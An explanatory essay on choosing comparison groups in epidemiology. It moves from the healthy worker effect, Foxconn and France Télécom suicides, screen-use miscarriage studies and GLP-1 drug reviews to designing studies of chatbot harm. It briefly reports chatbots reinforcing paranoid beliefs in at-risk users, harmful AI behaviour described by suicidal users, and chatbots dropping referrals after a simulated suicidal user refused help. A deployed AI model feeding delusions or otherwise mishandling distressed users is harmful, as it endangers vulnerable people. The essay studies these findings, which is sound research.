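Workers who face no particular hazard usually have fewer deaths than expected from national rates. *Health status of male steel workers at an electric arc furnace* gives ratios of observed to expected deaths of 0.70 to 0.85 for white men in such jobs. The gap was wider among French nuclear workers, whose ratio was 0.60 in follow-up to 2004 and 0.64 in follow-up to 2014, according to *Updated Mortality Analysis of SELTINE, the French Cohort of Nuclear Workers, 1968–2014*. The gap tends to shrink as workers age and retire.

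Thygesen, Hvidtfeldt and colleagues (2011), in *Quantification of the healthy worker effect*, studied Danish electricians because the trade has no generally acknowledged occupational disease. Men who worked as electricians at the start of the study and again two years later died at 0.60 times the rate of other Danish men of the same age. Work may improve health somewhat, but much of this difference probably arises because healthier men are more likely to get and keep such jobs.

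Investigators have to follow everyone who ever started using the chatbot, because counts of weekly users leave out people who stopped. Counting only current electricians has the same flaw. Electricians who went on long-term sick leave died the following year at almost 16 times the rate of those still at work, but by then they had dropped out of the group, which made the remaining electricians look healthier.

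The effect is strong for diseases of the heart, lungs and digestive system, and weak for cancer. Someone with chronic lung disease may be unfit for work for years before dying of it, but someone who dies of cancer at 60 usually had no signs of it when hired at 25.

Suicide is probably like lung disease in this respect, because depression, addiction and psychosis often lead people to lose their jobs. In *Suicide et activité professionnelle en France*, Cohidon, Geoffroy-Perez and colleagues linked employers' records to causes of death for French men aged 15 to 64. From 1976 to 2002, men in salaried jobs died by suicide at a rate of 25.1 per 100,000 a year, compared with 33.4 among all men of that age and 58.1 among men with no known salaried job. Losing a job can also make people suicidal, so selection may not account for the whole gap. Either way, a company whose employees died by suicide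 at the national rate would have a higher suicide rate than French employers in general.

### Comparing workers with other workers

The usual remedy is to find a comparison group that went through the same selection. Shah gives the example of British gas workers whom Richard Doll and colleagues studied in the 1960s. Heavily exposed men had 1.05 times the deaths that national rates predicted, which looks trivial. But unexposed gas workers had only 0.84 times the predicted deaths, so the heavily exposed men's death rate was 25% higher than theirs.

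Other employers can also supply the comparison group. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union directed microwaves at the US embassy in Moscow, and researchers compared deaths among its staff with deaths among staff at other embassies. *Microwaves in the cold war* reports the following ratios of observed deaths to deaths expected at US rates.

| Cause of death | Moscow | Other embassies |
|---|---|---|
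| All causes | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Heart disease | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Cancer | 0.89 | 1.1 |

The second column shows that embassy staff had few deaths wherever they served, so the first column is not evidence that microwaves halve the death rate.

When no such group is available, some researchers try to correct the ratio itself by dividing the ratio for the disease of interest by the ratio for all other causes. *A comparison of meta-analysis results with and without adjustment* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2021) uses this method for cancer among semiconductor workers. The method assumes that selection affects both ratios equally. When it doesn't, the correction can create an apparent excess, as it does with the embassy figures. Moscow staff had 32 deaths from causes other than cancer where US rates predicted about 86, a ratio of 0.37. Dividing their cancer ratio of 0.89 by 0.37 suggests that they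 had 2.4 times the normal cancer rate. The same calculation gives about 2.5 for the other embassies, where nobody was studying a microwave hazard. Both apparent excesses arise because hiring screens out heart disease much better than cancer.

Even sensible comparison groups can lead to different conclusions. After adjusting for sick leave, unemployment and other illnesses, Thygesen and colleagues found that the electricians died at 0.77 times the rate of the general population, 1.01 times the rate of construction workers and 1.24 times the rate of carpenters and bricklayers. Their mortality could therefore appear low, ordinary or high depending on the comparison group, even though their trade was chosen for its harmlessness. Thygesen and colleagues recommend choosing a suitable reference group, and it would be wise to report results for more than one.

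A group can also face a real hazard even when its overall death rate is low. *Cause-specific mortality among workers in asbestos mining and enrichment factories* found that Russian asbestos workers died at a lower overall rate than people in the surrounding region, yet the men with the highest exposure had significantly more lung cancer deaths than expected.

### Foxconn

In 2010, Foxconn, which assembles electronics for Apple and others, employed roughly 900,000 people in China. Fourteen of its workers were reported to have died by suicide that year, and several others survived attempts. Defenders of the company argued that a workforce the size of a city will have suicides. Fourteen deaths among 900,000 people is 1.6 per 100,000, while estimates of China's national rate ranged from about 10 to more than 20, depending on when they were made. Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, made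 a similar comparison with the US rate.

Taken literally, the figures would mean that working at Foxconn, or being fit enough to work there, cut the risk of suicide by at least 84%. The healthy worker effect is rarely that large. Among French employees, it was a reduction of about 25%. A ratio so far below 1 suggests that the two rates don't measure the same thing.

One reason is that most of Foxconn's assembly workers were in their late teens or twenties, and in China suicide was much more common among the old. If people the workers' age died by suicide at a rate of 4 per 100,000, the expected number of suicides at Foxconn would be 36 a year rather than 90 or more, and the ratio of actual to expected suicides would rise from 0.16 to 0.39.

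Most of the workers were also migrants from the countryside. Rural China had a higher suicide rate than the cities, so an analyst who used rural rates would expect more deaths and make Foxconn look better. But those who leave a village for factory work are generally younger and healthier than those who stay. Migrants who fall ill or can't cope often go home, and if they die there, people may not connect the death with the factory. Critics also blamed the long hours and the isolation of dormitory life. Comparing the workers with migrants in other factory dormitories would miss any harm common to all such dormitories, which a comparison with similar people who stayed in their villages would include.

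A larger problem is that the 14 deaths counted were mainly those at Foxconn's factories and dormitories, where they attracted attention, whereas a national rate includes suicides wherever they happen. If only a third of employees' suicides happened on company sites, the full number would be 42, or 1.17 times the 36 expected.

These adjustments use invented figures, so they don't show that Foxconn raised its workers' risk, only that the national comparison didn't rule it out. On-site deaths at similar factories would have been a fairer comparison. Most of the deaths also occurred in the first five months of the year, a cluster that needed explaining and that an annual average hides.

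### France Télécom

France Télécom, the former state telephone company now called Orange, planned for 22,000 employees to leave in the late 2000s. It could not lay off employees with civil-service status. According to Eurofound's *Wave of employee suicides sweep France Télécom* (2010), the company required staff to change jobs and locations frequently, and critics suspected this was a way to make them leave.

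As reports of suicides at the company multiplied in 2009, the statistician René Padieu argued in *La Croix* that there was no evidence of a wave. Twenty-four suicides in 19 months came to about 15 a year. The company had about 100,000 employees, a figure *The Independent* also used, so its suicide rate was below the national rate for people of working age.

Even the number of deaths was uncertain. Eurofound describes a death on 30 August 2009 as the company's 23rd of that year, which would mean about 35 a year. A member of parliament's written question to the Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 59193*, refers to 23 deaths in 18 months, or about 15 a year. Management later reported 32 from the start of 2008 to 1 December 2009, or about 17 a year, which fits the 18-month period better.

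The main objection to Padieu's comparison is that a company's employees are not representative of the national population. Desprat, Baudelot and colleagues (2021), in *Les suicides liés au travail et au chômage*, point out that employees all have jobs, are more often men and are usually better educated than the population as a whole. In France, people with jobs and people with more education have lower suicide rates, while men's rate is about three times women's.

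A rough calculation shows that the choice of comparison population can change whether France Télécom's suicide count looks high. *Suicides et société* (2014), the record of a public debate among statisticians and sociologists from Les cafés de la statistique, gives annual rates of 26 per 100,000 for French men and 8 for women. If two thirds of France Télécom's staff were men, 100,000 employees would have 20 suicides a year at those rates. Multiplying by three quarters, the ratio that Cohidon and colleagues' figures imply for employed men, lowers the expected number to 15. Management's figure of 17 a year is below the 20 expected from general population rates but above the 15 expected after adjusting for employment.

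Further adjustments for age and occupation would move the expected number of deaths in opposite directions. The average employee was 47, according to a government answer in the Assemblée nationale, and French suicide rates have a peak at around 45. Cohidon and colleagues found that managers died by suicide at about a third of the rate of manual workers, so the expected number of deaths should be lower for a company with many managers.

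Chance adds more uncertainty than any of these. Thirty-two deaths in 23 months are consistent with an underlying rate of 11 to 24 a year. If the correct expected number was 15 a year, the company might have raised its employees' risk by half or had no effect. Desprat and colleagues note that dividing the staff into groups of more similar people would not have helped, because each group would have had even fewer deaths.

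France Télécom's personnel director preferred to compare the company with its own past, citing 28 suicides in 2000 and 29 in 2002. This comparison avoids some of the differences between employees and the nation, and it favours the company. Even if the company had 22,000 more employees in 2000, 28 deaths would be a rate of 23 per 100,000, higher than in 2008 and 2009. But the comparison is valid only if the company found and counted deaths the same way in both periods.

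Padieu did not treat a normal rate as proof that there was no special risk. At the 2014 debate he discussed the French police, who had about 50 suicides that year when about 40 were expected. Chance alone would produce 50 or more in about one year out of 14. He said such figures could neither establish nor rule out a special risk among police officers.

Desprat and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the police data. They cite research by the sociologist Nicolas Bourgoin, whose work Padieu also used, showing that officers' overall suicide rate was close to that of comparable people. But police suicides peaked at ages 35 to 39 and in September, unlike suicides in the wider population. These patterns suggest that the job had some influence even though the overall rate was not unusual.

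The two sides also disagreed about what individual cases can show. Baudelot argues that a single suicide caused by working conditions is significant whatever the company's rate. The sociologist François Vatin, who spoke at the debate with Padieu, warned that an inquiry into any one suicide will turn up personal troubles too, because the people who die in a bad workplace tend to be the more fragile ones. He thought only a statistical excess could isolate the effect of work. Both points seem right, which makes it hard to judge a company with 100,000 employees, because its statistics are unreliable at that size but nobody can dismiss its cases as one person's misfortune.

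In December 2019, a Paris criminal court convicted the company and several former executives, including chief executive Didier Lombard, of institutional moral harassment. An appeal court upheld Lombard's conviction in 2022, and France's highest court rejected his final appeal in January 2025. The judges held that a company policy can itself be harassment if managers knowingly degrade working conditions to push staff out. French law defines moral harassment as repeated acts whose purpose or effect is to degrade working conditions in a way likely to harm an employee's rights, dignity, health or career. Prosecutors therefore did not have to prove that the company's suicide rate was above the national rate, and the convictions don't show that it was.

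### A bias that runs both ways

Employees are usually healthier than the general population, but users of a product may be healthier or less healthy. As with the difference in rates earlier, the observed ratio combines the gap that existed anyway with the AI's effect:

observed ratio = (users' risk without the AI ÷ population's risk) × (users' risk with the AI ÷ users' risk without it)

In the following invented cases, the general population has 10 cases of some harm per 100,000 people a year.

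| | Low-risk users | High-risk users |
|---|---|---|
| Users' rate without the AI | 5 | 20 |
| Effect of the AI | Raises risk by 60% | Lowers risk by 25% |
| Users' rate with the AI | 8 | 15 |
| Ratio to the general population | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Ratio to users' own rate without the AI | 1.6 | 0.75 |

The ratio of users' harm rate to the general population's makes the harmful product look protective and the helpful one look dangerous, so a regulator who relied on it would restrict the wrong product.

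The formula also shows how precisely an investigator needs to know users' prior risk. Suppose a study finds a ratio of 1.2, and users' prior risk could be anywhere from half to double the population's. The AI's true effect could then be anything from a 40% reduction to a 140% increase. Collecting more cases would make the estimate of 1.2 more precise but would not narrow that range.

### Who uses chatbots

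Chatbot users are now too varied to share a single prior risk. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, cites Pew Research Center surveys in which about 50% of US adults and 64% of US teenagers used chatbots. About a quarter of adults and 28% of teenagers used them almost daily. If half of all adults use a product, users as a whole can have at most twice the average adult's risk, which would happen only if every case occurred among them, though smaller groups of users can exceed that limit.

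One such group is people who turn to chatbots for comfort. Pew found that 14% of US adults used chatbots for companionship or emotional support, which would be about 28% of adult users. A UK AI Security Institute report that JCOTS also cites found that about a third of respondents had used AI for emotional support in the past year. People who seek support are more likely than others to be lonely or distressed already. McBain and colleagues found higher use among young people in touch with a clinician, which is consistent with this.

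Other groups probably have a lower risk than average. Nearly all of a coding assistant's users have jobs, so comparing them with the national population would repeat the mistake that Thygesen and colleagues demonstrated with electricians.

The same group of users can have a higher rate of one harm than the general population and a lower rate of another. Worldwide, young adults have a lower suicide rate than older people, so a young user base should have fewer suicides than average. But schizophrenia and related disorders typically begin between the late teens and the mid-twenties, so the same users should have more first episodes of psychosis. Adjusting for age corrects for this, but not for differences among people of the same age.

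### Psychosis risk and heavy use

*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on such differences. In July 2025, Buck and Maheux surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They excluded 51 for missing answers or failed attention checks. The other 952 completed a 21-item questionnaire about unusual experiences, such as suspicious thoughts, and how distressing they were. Buck and Maheux classed the 28% who scored 20 or more as at elevated risk of psychosis. This is a screening result, and most of these people would not go on to develop a psychotic illness.

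People at elevated risk were about as likely to have tried generative AI as people at low risk (about 90% compared with 88%), but the two groups used it differently.

| Among people who had used generative AI | Low risk | Elevated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Used it several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% |
| Started six or more conversations on a day of use | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| Saw it as a friend | 28.9% | 50.6% |
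| Saw it as a therapist | 22.0% | 46.5% |
| Agreed that AI gave them facts about how others were working to harm them | 3.1% | 17.0% |

Psychosis symptoms were also more closely associated with use for emotional support than with use for routine tasks. The paper's abstract lists sessions longer than 30 minutes among the differences, but the detailed results show no significant difference in the share of such sessions (13.3% against 10.4%).

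These results show that copying Doll's comparison of heavily exposed and unexposed workers could mislead, because chatbot users choose how much they use AI, whereas a gas worker's exposure depended largely on his job. In Buck and Maheux's sample, people at elevated risk made up 47% of those who used AI several times a day and 26% of those who used it less. Suppose that 1% of the elevated-risk group and 0.1% of the low-risk group have a psychotic episode each year, and that AI has no effect on either rate. The heaviest users would still have about 1.6 times as many episodes per person as the others. Comparing everyone who had ever used AI with everyone who hadn't would give a ratio of 1.1, because those two groups had similar shares of people at elevated risk.

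The sample isn't representative. Its members take surveys online for money, so they probably use more technology than their peers, and nearly nine in ten had tried generative AI. The exact percentages may not apply to all young Americans, let alone to older adults or people in other countries.

Buck and Maheux's survey was also *cross-sectional*, meaning that it measured everything at one time. It found 53 people who were at elevated risk and used AI several times a day, but it can't show whether the risk or the heavy use came first. Some may have had symptoms for years and turned to a chatbot because they were lonely or because it would engage with their suspicions. Others may have developed symptoms after they began using AI heavily. A third factor, such as insomnia or losing a job, could also have led to both.

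The similar scores of users and non-users don't rule out an effect of AI use. On average, people who had used AI scored 0.85 points higher on the symptom questionnaire than people who never had. Only 106 people had never used AI, so the true difference could be anywhere from 2.6 points lower to 4.3 points higher. A modest effect of ordinary use could easily fall within that range, and an effect confined to heavy users might hardly change the average.

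The fair comparison depends on whether the symptoms or the heavy chatbot use came first. If the symptoms came first, investigators should compare heavy users with other people who have similar symptoms. If heavy use caused the symptoms, that comparison would hide part of the harm, because it would treat damage done by the chatbot as a trait users brought with them. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure symptoms before people begin using a chatbot heavily and then follow those people over time.

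## Comparing users with similar people who do not use the AI

Researchers can find out whether symptoms or heavy chatbot use came first by running a *matched cohort study*. They record people's health before any of them use the chatbot, match those who start using it with similar people who don't, and then count the cases in both groups. The work has five steps:

1. Give each user a start date, normally the day of first use, and give the same date to the matching non-users.
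2. Record whatever might affect the harm, such as age, earlier diagnoses and loneliness, using only information from before the start date.
3. Match or weight the non-users so that the two groups had similar characteristics at the start.
4. Look for cases in both groups in the same way and over the same period, since software that flags crises only among users would inflate their rate.
5. Divide the users' rate of harm by the non-users' rate.

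A badly chosen start date can make a chatbot that has no effect on harm look protective. Suppose 1% of people come to some harm each year whether or not they use a chatbot, and those who come to harm stop using it. An analyst defines "users" as people who kept using it for at least six months, but counts harm over a full year. Nobody who came to harm in the first six months can qualify as a user, so users appear to come to harm about half as often as non-users. Researchers avoid this by following everyone who starts using the chatbot from their first use, which epidemiologists call a *new-user design*. This also lets them measure loneliness or depression before the chatbot could have changed either.

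### Matching, weighting and propensity scores

The earlier example of confounding by depression can show how matching works. As before, 4,000 of 10,000 users and 1,000 of 10,000 non-users had depression at the start, and the chatbot has no effect. The yearly risk of harm is now 2% for people who had depression at the start and 0.2% for everyone else.

| | Users | Cases | Non-users | Cases | Risk ratio |
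|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier depression | 4,000 | 80 | 1,000 | 20 | 1.0 |
| No earlier depression | 6,000 | 12 | 9,000 | 18 | 1.0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 92 | 10,000 | 38 | 2.4 |

The crude ratio is again 2.4, but users and non-users with the same history have the same risk, so the ratio within each row, or *stratum*, is 1.0. To get a single figure, an analyst can weight the non-users to match the users. Each non-user with depression counts four times, because four times as many users as non-users have depression, and each non-user without depression counts as two thirds. The weighted non-users then have 4 × 20 + ⅔ × 18 = 92 cases, the same number as the users.

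Matching each user with one non-user would also give a ratio of 1.0, but it would leave out 3,000 users with depression because only 1,000 non-users had it. If the chatbot mainly harms people with depression, matching would understate the increase in harm among users as a whole. For example, if the chatbot doubled the risk for people with depression to 4%, users would have 172 cases instead of 92, a ratio of 1.9. Matched users would have 52 cases and matched non-users 32, a ratio of 1.6.

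Exact matching becomes impractical when there are many characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 types of people, and six age bands raise that to 6,144, so many of the 10,000 users would have no exact counterpart. Researchers often combine the characteristics into a *propensity score*, the estimated probability that someone with those characteristics is a user. They estimate it with a statistical model, then match users with non-users who have similar scores. If the model is right, large groups of users and non-users with the same scores will have similar characteristics on average, although two individuals with the same score may be quite different.

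In the example, 4,000 of the 5,000 people with depression use the chatbot, so their score is 0.8. Of the other 15,000 people, 6,000 use it, so their score is 0.4. Weighting each non-user by *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the score, gives weights of 4 and ⅔ again.

The score balances only what researchers measured, and only as well as they measured it. If medical records included half of the depression cases in both groups, adjusting for recorded depression would lower the ratio from 2.4 to about 1.4, not to 1. Records probably miss a lot of distress among young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice, because most such users in McBain and colleagues' survey had not recently discussed their mental health with a clinician.

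### Adjusting for damage the chatbot did

The numbers in the table could also describe a harmful chatbot. Suppose the rows show loneliness six months after the start date instead of depression before it. At the start, 10% of each group was lonely. The chatbot then led some users to withdraw from their friends, so after six months 40% of users were lonely, compared with 10% of non-users. If 2% of lonely people and 0.2% of others then come to harm, there are again 92 cases among users and 38 among non-users.

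In this example, the chatbot caused the 54 additional cases. But an analyst who adjusts for loneliness at six months will still find a ratio of 1.0 in each stratum and conclude that the chatbot is harmless. The counts are identical in the two examples, so researchers can't tell from them which analysis is right. They have to know whether people became lonely before or after they started using the chatbot. Adjusting a cross-sectional survey for current loneliness could therefore remove a bias, a real effect or some of each.

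### Video display terminals and miscarriage

Finding suitable non-users can be the hardest part of a cohort study, as researchers discovered during an early health scare about office computers. In 1980, a cluster of birth defects was reported among women at the *Toronto Star* who used video display terminals (computer screens). About a dozen such clusters eventually emerged, and many people suspected radiation from the screens. *Miscarriage and Video Display Terminals* (Foster, 1993) lists problems in 8 of 12 pregnancies at Sears, Roebuck in Dallas and 7 of 8 at the solicitor general's offices in Ottawa.

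Foster points out that roughly one pregnancy in five ends in miscarriage and that 10 million North American women used the screens, so chance alone would produce many clusters every year. With a one-in-five risk, the probability of 8 or more miscarriages in 12 pregnancies is about 1 in 1,700. If 5% of the 10 million women became pregnant in a year, and their workplaces had 12 pregnancies each, there would be about 42,000 workplaces, and about 24 of them would have 8 or more miscarriages.

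The reported clusters also combined different problems, including premature births, birth defects and breathing difficulties in newborns. If 30% of pregnancies had at least one problem on such a list, about 400 workplaces a year would have 8 or more affected pregnancies out of 12. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational health, reports that evaluations of the clusters found nothing beyond what chance would produce.

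That did not prove the screens were safe, so researchers began comparing users with non-users. In 1988 Goldhaber and colleagues reported that women who used screens for more than 20 hours a week in early pregnancy had 1.8 times the risk of miscarriage. But according to Foster, they surveyed women about screen use up to three years after the pregnancy, when the scare was well known. Women who had miscarried may have been more likely to report using a screen.

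Some studies also had comparison groups with many women without jobs. The ILO Encyclopaedia notes that this could bias the results in either direction. The healthy worker effect makes employed women look healthier. But women who have children may stop working, while those who lose a pregnancy keep working, which makes employed women look less healthy.

Researchers at NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research, wanted non-users who resembled the users in everything except having a screen. In *The NIOSH Study of Reproductive Outcomes Among Video Display Terminal Operators*, Schnorr (1990) calls finding such a group their greatest problem. After considering employers such as insurers, airlines and government departments, they chose telephone operators. They compared directory assistance operators, who looked up numbers on a screen all day, with general operators, who mostly helped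 callers place long-distance calls. The general operators read numbers from small illuminated displays. The two jobs required the same education and had similar pay, and a computer monitored calls in both.

For *Investigation of Spontaneous Abortion Among Video Display Terminal Users* (1991), Schnorr, Grajewski and colleagues interviewed 2,430 women and analysed 882 pregnancies. The miscarriage rate was 14.8% among screen users and 15.9% among the other operators. After adjustment for smoking, alcohol, thyroid disorders and earlier miscarriages, the odds of miscarriage (miscarriages divided by live births) were 0.93 times as high among screen users, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 1.38. Women who spent more hours at a screen had no higher risk. The study was too small to rule out a modest increase, but it ruled out the very large increases that some people had inferred from the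 clusters.

The researchers determined screen use from payroll records, and the interviews showed that relying on women's own reports would have been less accurate. About 52% of general operators who had not used a screen during pregnancy said that they had, perhaps because they counted their small displays as screens. Only 4% of actual screen users said they had not used one. If screens had doubled the risk of miscarriage, from 15% to 30%, in two groups of equal size, these errors would have made the risk for women who reported using a screen appear only 1.5 times as high as for those who didn't. Researchers studying chatbots could avoid this problem by using companies' logs instead of asking people how much they chat.

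Choosing such similar jobs also limited what the study could show. Both were stressful, so any harm caused by the stress of computerised work would have affected both groups. The researchers had planned to ask about stress, but Schnorr says the White House's Office of Management and Budget had those questions removed. Both groups also had similar exposure to extremely low-frequency electromagnetic fields. A later Finnish study found that women exposed to strong magnetic fields from their screens had 3.4 times the risk of women whose exposure was undetectable. The ILO Encyclopaedia concludes that ordinary screen work does not appear to raise the risk, but that this may not hold for the few screens that produced strong fields.

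### Active comparators and weight-loss drugs

Unlike telephone operators, who used screens because their job required it, patients take a drug because of a health problem. If that problem also raises their risk of the harm, the drug will look dangerous even if it doesn't cause the harm. Epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication*. It complicates research on whether the acne drug isotretinoin causes depression, because severe acne can itself make people depressed. One remedy is an *active comparator*, a group of people who use an alternative for the same purpose.

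The US drug regulator, the FDA, used active comparators when it investigated GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity and include Wegovy and Ozempic. The investigation began in July 2023 after reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour among patients (FDA, 2026). The FDA's preliminary review in January 2024 found no link, but The Republic reports that officials could not rule out a small risk. The European Union's regulator also started a review in July 2023, after reports from Iceland, and concluded in April 2024 that the evidence did not support a causal link.

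The FDA then pooled 91 trials in which 107,910 patients had received either a GLP-1 drug or a placebo, and found no increased risk. It also used insurance claims from people with type 2 diabetes to compare about 1.16 million who had just started a GLP-1 drug with 1.08 million who had just started an SGLT2 inhibitor, another type of diabetes drug. After adjusting for differences between the groups at the start, it found no increased risk of intentional self-harm, including among patients who also had obesity.

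In January 2026, the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour from the labels of Wegovy, Saxenda and Zepbound. The trials and the cohort study compensate for some of each other's weaknesses. The trials randomly assigned participants but had few cases of suicidal behaviour. The cohort was very large, but insurance claims usually record self-harm only if someone received medical care, and they contain little information about suicidal thoughts.

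An active comparator has to be used for a similar purpose and have a known, preferably negligible, effect on the harm. Older weight-loss drugs would have been a more obvious comparison for Wegovy because they meet the first condition, but they may not meet the second. The FDA says reports about older drugs were the basis for putting warnings about suicidal thoughts on weight-loss medicines. If an older drug did raise that risk, a GLP-1 drug with no effect would look protective beside it.

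The choice of comparator mattered even more for NAION, an eye condition in which reduced blood flow to the optic nerve can cause permanent vision loss. In November 2026, the FDA required all GLP-1 drugs to carry a warning about a potential increase in NAION risk (FDA, *MedWatch Alert*, 2026). EconoTimes' *FDA Requires GLP-1 Labels to Note a Potential NAION Risk* (2026) reports that an FDA study found an increased risk compared with DPP-4 inhibitors, another type of diabetes drug, but not compared with SGLT2 inhibitors.

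Suppose there were 12 cases of NAION per 100,000 people a year among users of GLP-1 drugs, 12 among users of SGLT2 inhibitors and 8 among users of DPP-4 inhibitors. The rate ratios would be 1.0 compared with SGLT2 users and 1.5 compared with DPP-4 users, but they wouldn't show which group better represents what would have happened to GLP-1 users without the drug. Patients on one of the other drugs might have been healthier or sicker, or that drug might itself affect the risk. The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2026) notes that people on GLP-1 drugs usually already have risk factors for NAION, such as diabetes or high blood pressure.

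The randomised trials were inconclusive because they included only 15 probable cases, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026). By chance alone, 15 cases would split 10 to 5 or more unevenly between two equal groups about three times in ten.

### Refusals in the Interphone study

Even a well-chosen comparison group becomes unrepresentative if too many of its members refuse to take part. This happened in Interphone, a 13-country study of mobile phones and brain tumours that published its main results in 2010. It was a *case-control study*, meaning that researchers started with patients and healthy people, called controls, and asked both about their past phone use. They then compared the two groups' odds of having used a phone regularly.

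For glioma, a common type of brain tumour, the odds ratio was 0.81, as if mobile phones protected people from cancer. The researchers suspected that this was partly because some people had refused to take part. About 64% of glioma patients participated, but only 53% of controls. The researchers asked some of the people who had refused a few short questions. Among controls, 56% of these refusers were regular mobile phone users, compared with 69% of participants. People without a mobile phone were probably less interested in joining a study about them.

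Suppose 60% of people use a phone, phone use has no effect on tumours, and researchers approach 1,000 patients and 1,000 controls. All the patients take part, so there are 600 phone users and 400 non-users, which gives odds of phone use of 1.5. Among controls, 60% of phone users take part but only 45% of non-users, which leaves 360 users and 180 non-users, or odds of 2. The odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 2, or 0.75, so phones look protective only because non-users in the control group refused more often than users.

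The Interphone researchers estimated that refusals to take part had lowered their odds ratio by about 10%, which would explain roughly half of the apparent protection. In another analysis, they left out people who had never used a phone regularly and compared heavy users with the lightest users. For the tenth of users with the most call time, the odds ratio for glioma rose from 1.40 to 1.82. This comparison avoids bias from non-users refusing to take part, but it still relies on people's memory of their calls, and some of the heaviest users reported implausible amounts.

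A chatbot study could go wrong in the same way. If researchers advertise a study of AI and mental health, non-users may ignore it unless they have strong feelings about AI or a problem they want to discuss. Schnorr and colleagues reduced this risk by describing their study only as one of pregnancy among office workers. Participation was similar in the two groups, at 78% of directory assistance operators and 75% of general operators. Researchers who link chatbot logs to health registers could avoid many refusals if they don't have to ask each person for consent.

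### Comparison groups for chatbot users

Investigators who want to know whether chatbots make distressed people worse have several possible comparison groups, each with its own biases.

| Comparison group | What they share with the chatbot's users | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| People who search the web about their distress | They looked for help online, without speaking to anyone | They may be more severely ill, which would make the chatbot look safer |
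| Helpline callers | They told someone about their distress | They may be in a more acute crisis, but the call may also lower their risk |
| Members of online support forums | They wrote about their problems to strangers | Other members may help or harm them |
| Users of another chatbot | They chose a similar product | Any harm that both products cause disappears from the comparison |
| People who use the same chatbot only for practical tasks | They use the same product, and the company holds similar records on them | Fewer were distressed at the start, which would make the chatbot look more dangerous |

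Web searchers and forum members may be closer matches for chatbot users than people in therapy are. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety where they would seek help if they had suicidal thoughts. People who were more willing to turn to a chatbot were also more willing to use anonymous online sources. Willingness to use a chatbot was not correlated with willingness to turn to professionals, or to friends and family as a group.

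In a study of 58 people by Heo and colleagues, participants with more severe anxiety were more inclined to use a chatbot, but not more inclined to use other sources of help. Researchers who ran a cohort study without measuring anxiety beforehand could therefore blame the chatbot for harm that anxiety had caused. These findings are tentative, because the sample was too small to detect weak correlations and intentions may differ from behaviour. The study also didn't track what happened to participants afterwards, so its results can help researchers design a cohort study but don't show whether chatbots cause harm.

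People who search online about suicide can be an unusually high-risk group. *Characteristics of Suicidal Patients Who Engaged in Suicide-Related Internet Use* surveyed British patients with suicidal thoughts in the past year. Among those who had gone online for suicide-related reasons, 35.0% had such thoughts daily or almost daily, compared with 17.9% of the others. If the chatbot's users were more like the average suicidal patient, comparing them with these searchers could make a harmful chatbot look safe.

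People who use a chatbot only for practical tasks may be a poor comparison group for people who use it for emotional support, because they may be at lower risk to begin with. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Most were already in clinical care, and their most common reason for turning to AI was that they didn't want to burden others. The paper cites earlier research linking the feeling of being a burden to suicidal thoughts. The motive for using the chatbot may therefore be a risk factor that people who use it only for practical tasks don't share, which would bias the comparison through confounding by indication.

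Varadarajan and colleagues also found that participants with suicidal thoughts in the past year reported more harmful behaviour by the AI and more reliance on it. The chatbots may have treated these people worse, or people in a worse state may have used them more, giving more opportunities for something to go wrong. Like Buck and Maheux's survey, this one could not distinguish between these explanations.

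Comparing one chatbot with another reduces the difference in motives, but the result depends on which chatbots the researchers compare. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and turned down every suggestion to seek outside help, up to ten times. All the chatbots recommended help at first, but the average number of refusals before a chatbot stopped recommending it ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

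Nobody yet knows which behaviour is better for users. When the user refused its advice, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating it but rarely asked whether the user was safe, while Claude Opus 5.5 asked every time but almost never repeated the advice. If one approach turned out to be much safer, a chatbot with average results could look dangerous compared with one rival and protective compared with another. Chatbots also change quickly. Six of the 17 came out during the month of testing, and in all five pairs of successive versions, the newer one stopped repeating its advice sooner. A year-long cohort study would have to record which version each person used and when.

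Using several comparison groups with opposite biases can be more informative than looking for a perfect one. Suppose a chatbot's distressed users have 1.3 times the harm rate of web searchers and 2.5 times the rate of people who use the chatbot only for practical tasks. If searchers were at higher risk than the distressed users to begin with, and practical users at lower risk, the true ratio would lie between 1.3 and 2.5. If the ratios were instead 0.7 and 2.5, the chatbot could be raising the harm rate, lowering it or leaving it unchanged.

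Evidence from such comparisons is still limited. In August 2026, JCOTS found little scientific evidence that chatbots' design features cause emotional harm in the population as a whole, but it considered the risks serious enough to recommend legislation.

### The shrinking pool of non-users

Comparisons with non-users become harder as more people adopt AI. The NIOSH researchers faced this problem with computer screens. General operators began to get screens after December 1986, so Schnorr and colleagues counted only pregnancies that ended by then. In 1990, they had to measure emissions from the old displays at two offices outside the study area, because switching off the screens in the original offices would have interfered with emergency calls.

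The people who still don't use the AI are also increasingly unusual. Suppose 10,000 people in a town of 100,000 are too ill, poor or isolated to take up new technology, and 4% of them come to some harm each year, compared with 1% of everyone else. Suppose also that a chatbot has no effect on anyone's risk.

| | Early adoption | Late adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 30,000 | 85,000 |
| Users' harm rate | 1.0% | 1.0% |
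| Non-users | 70,000 | 15,000 |
| Non-users' harm rate | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Crude ratio | 0.7 | 0.33 |

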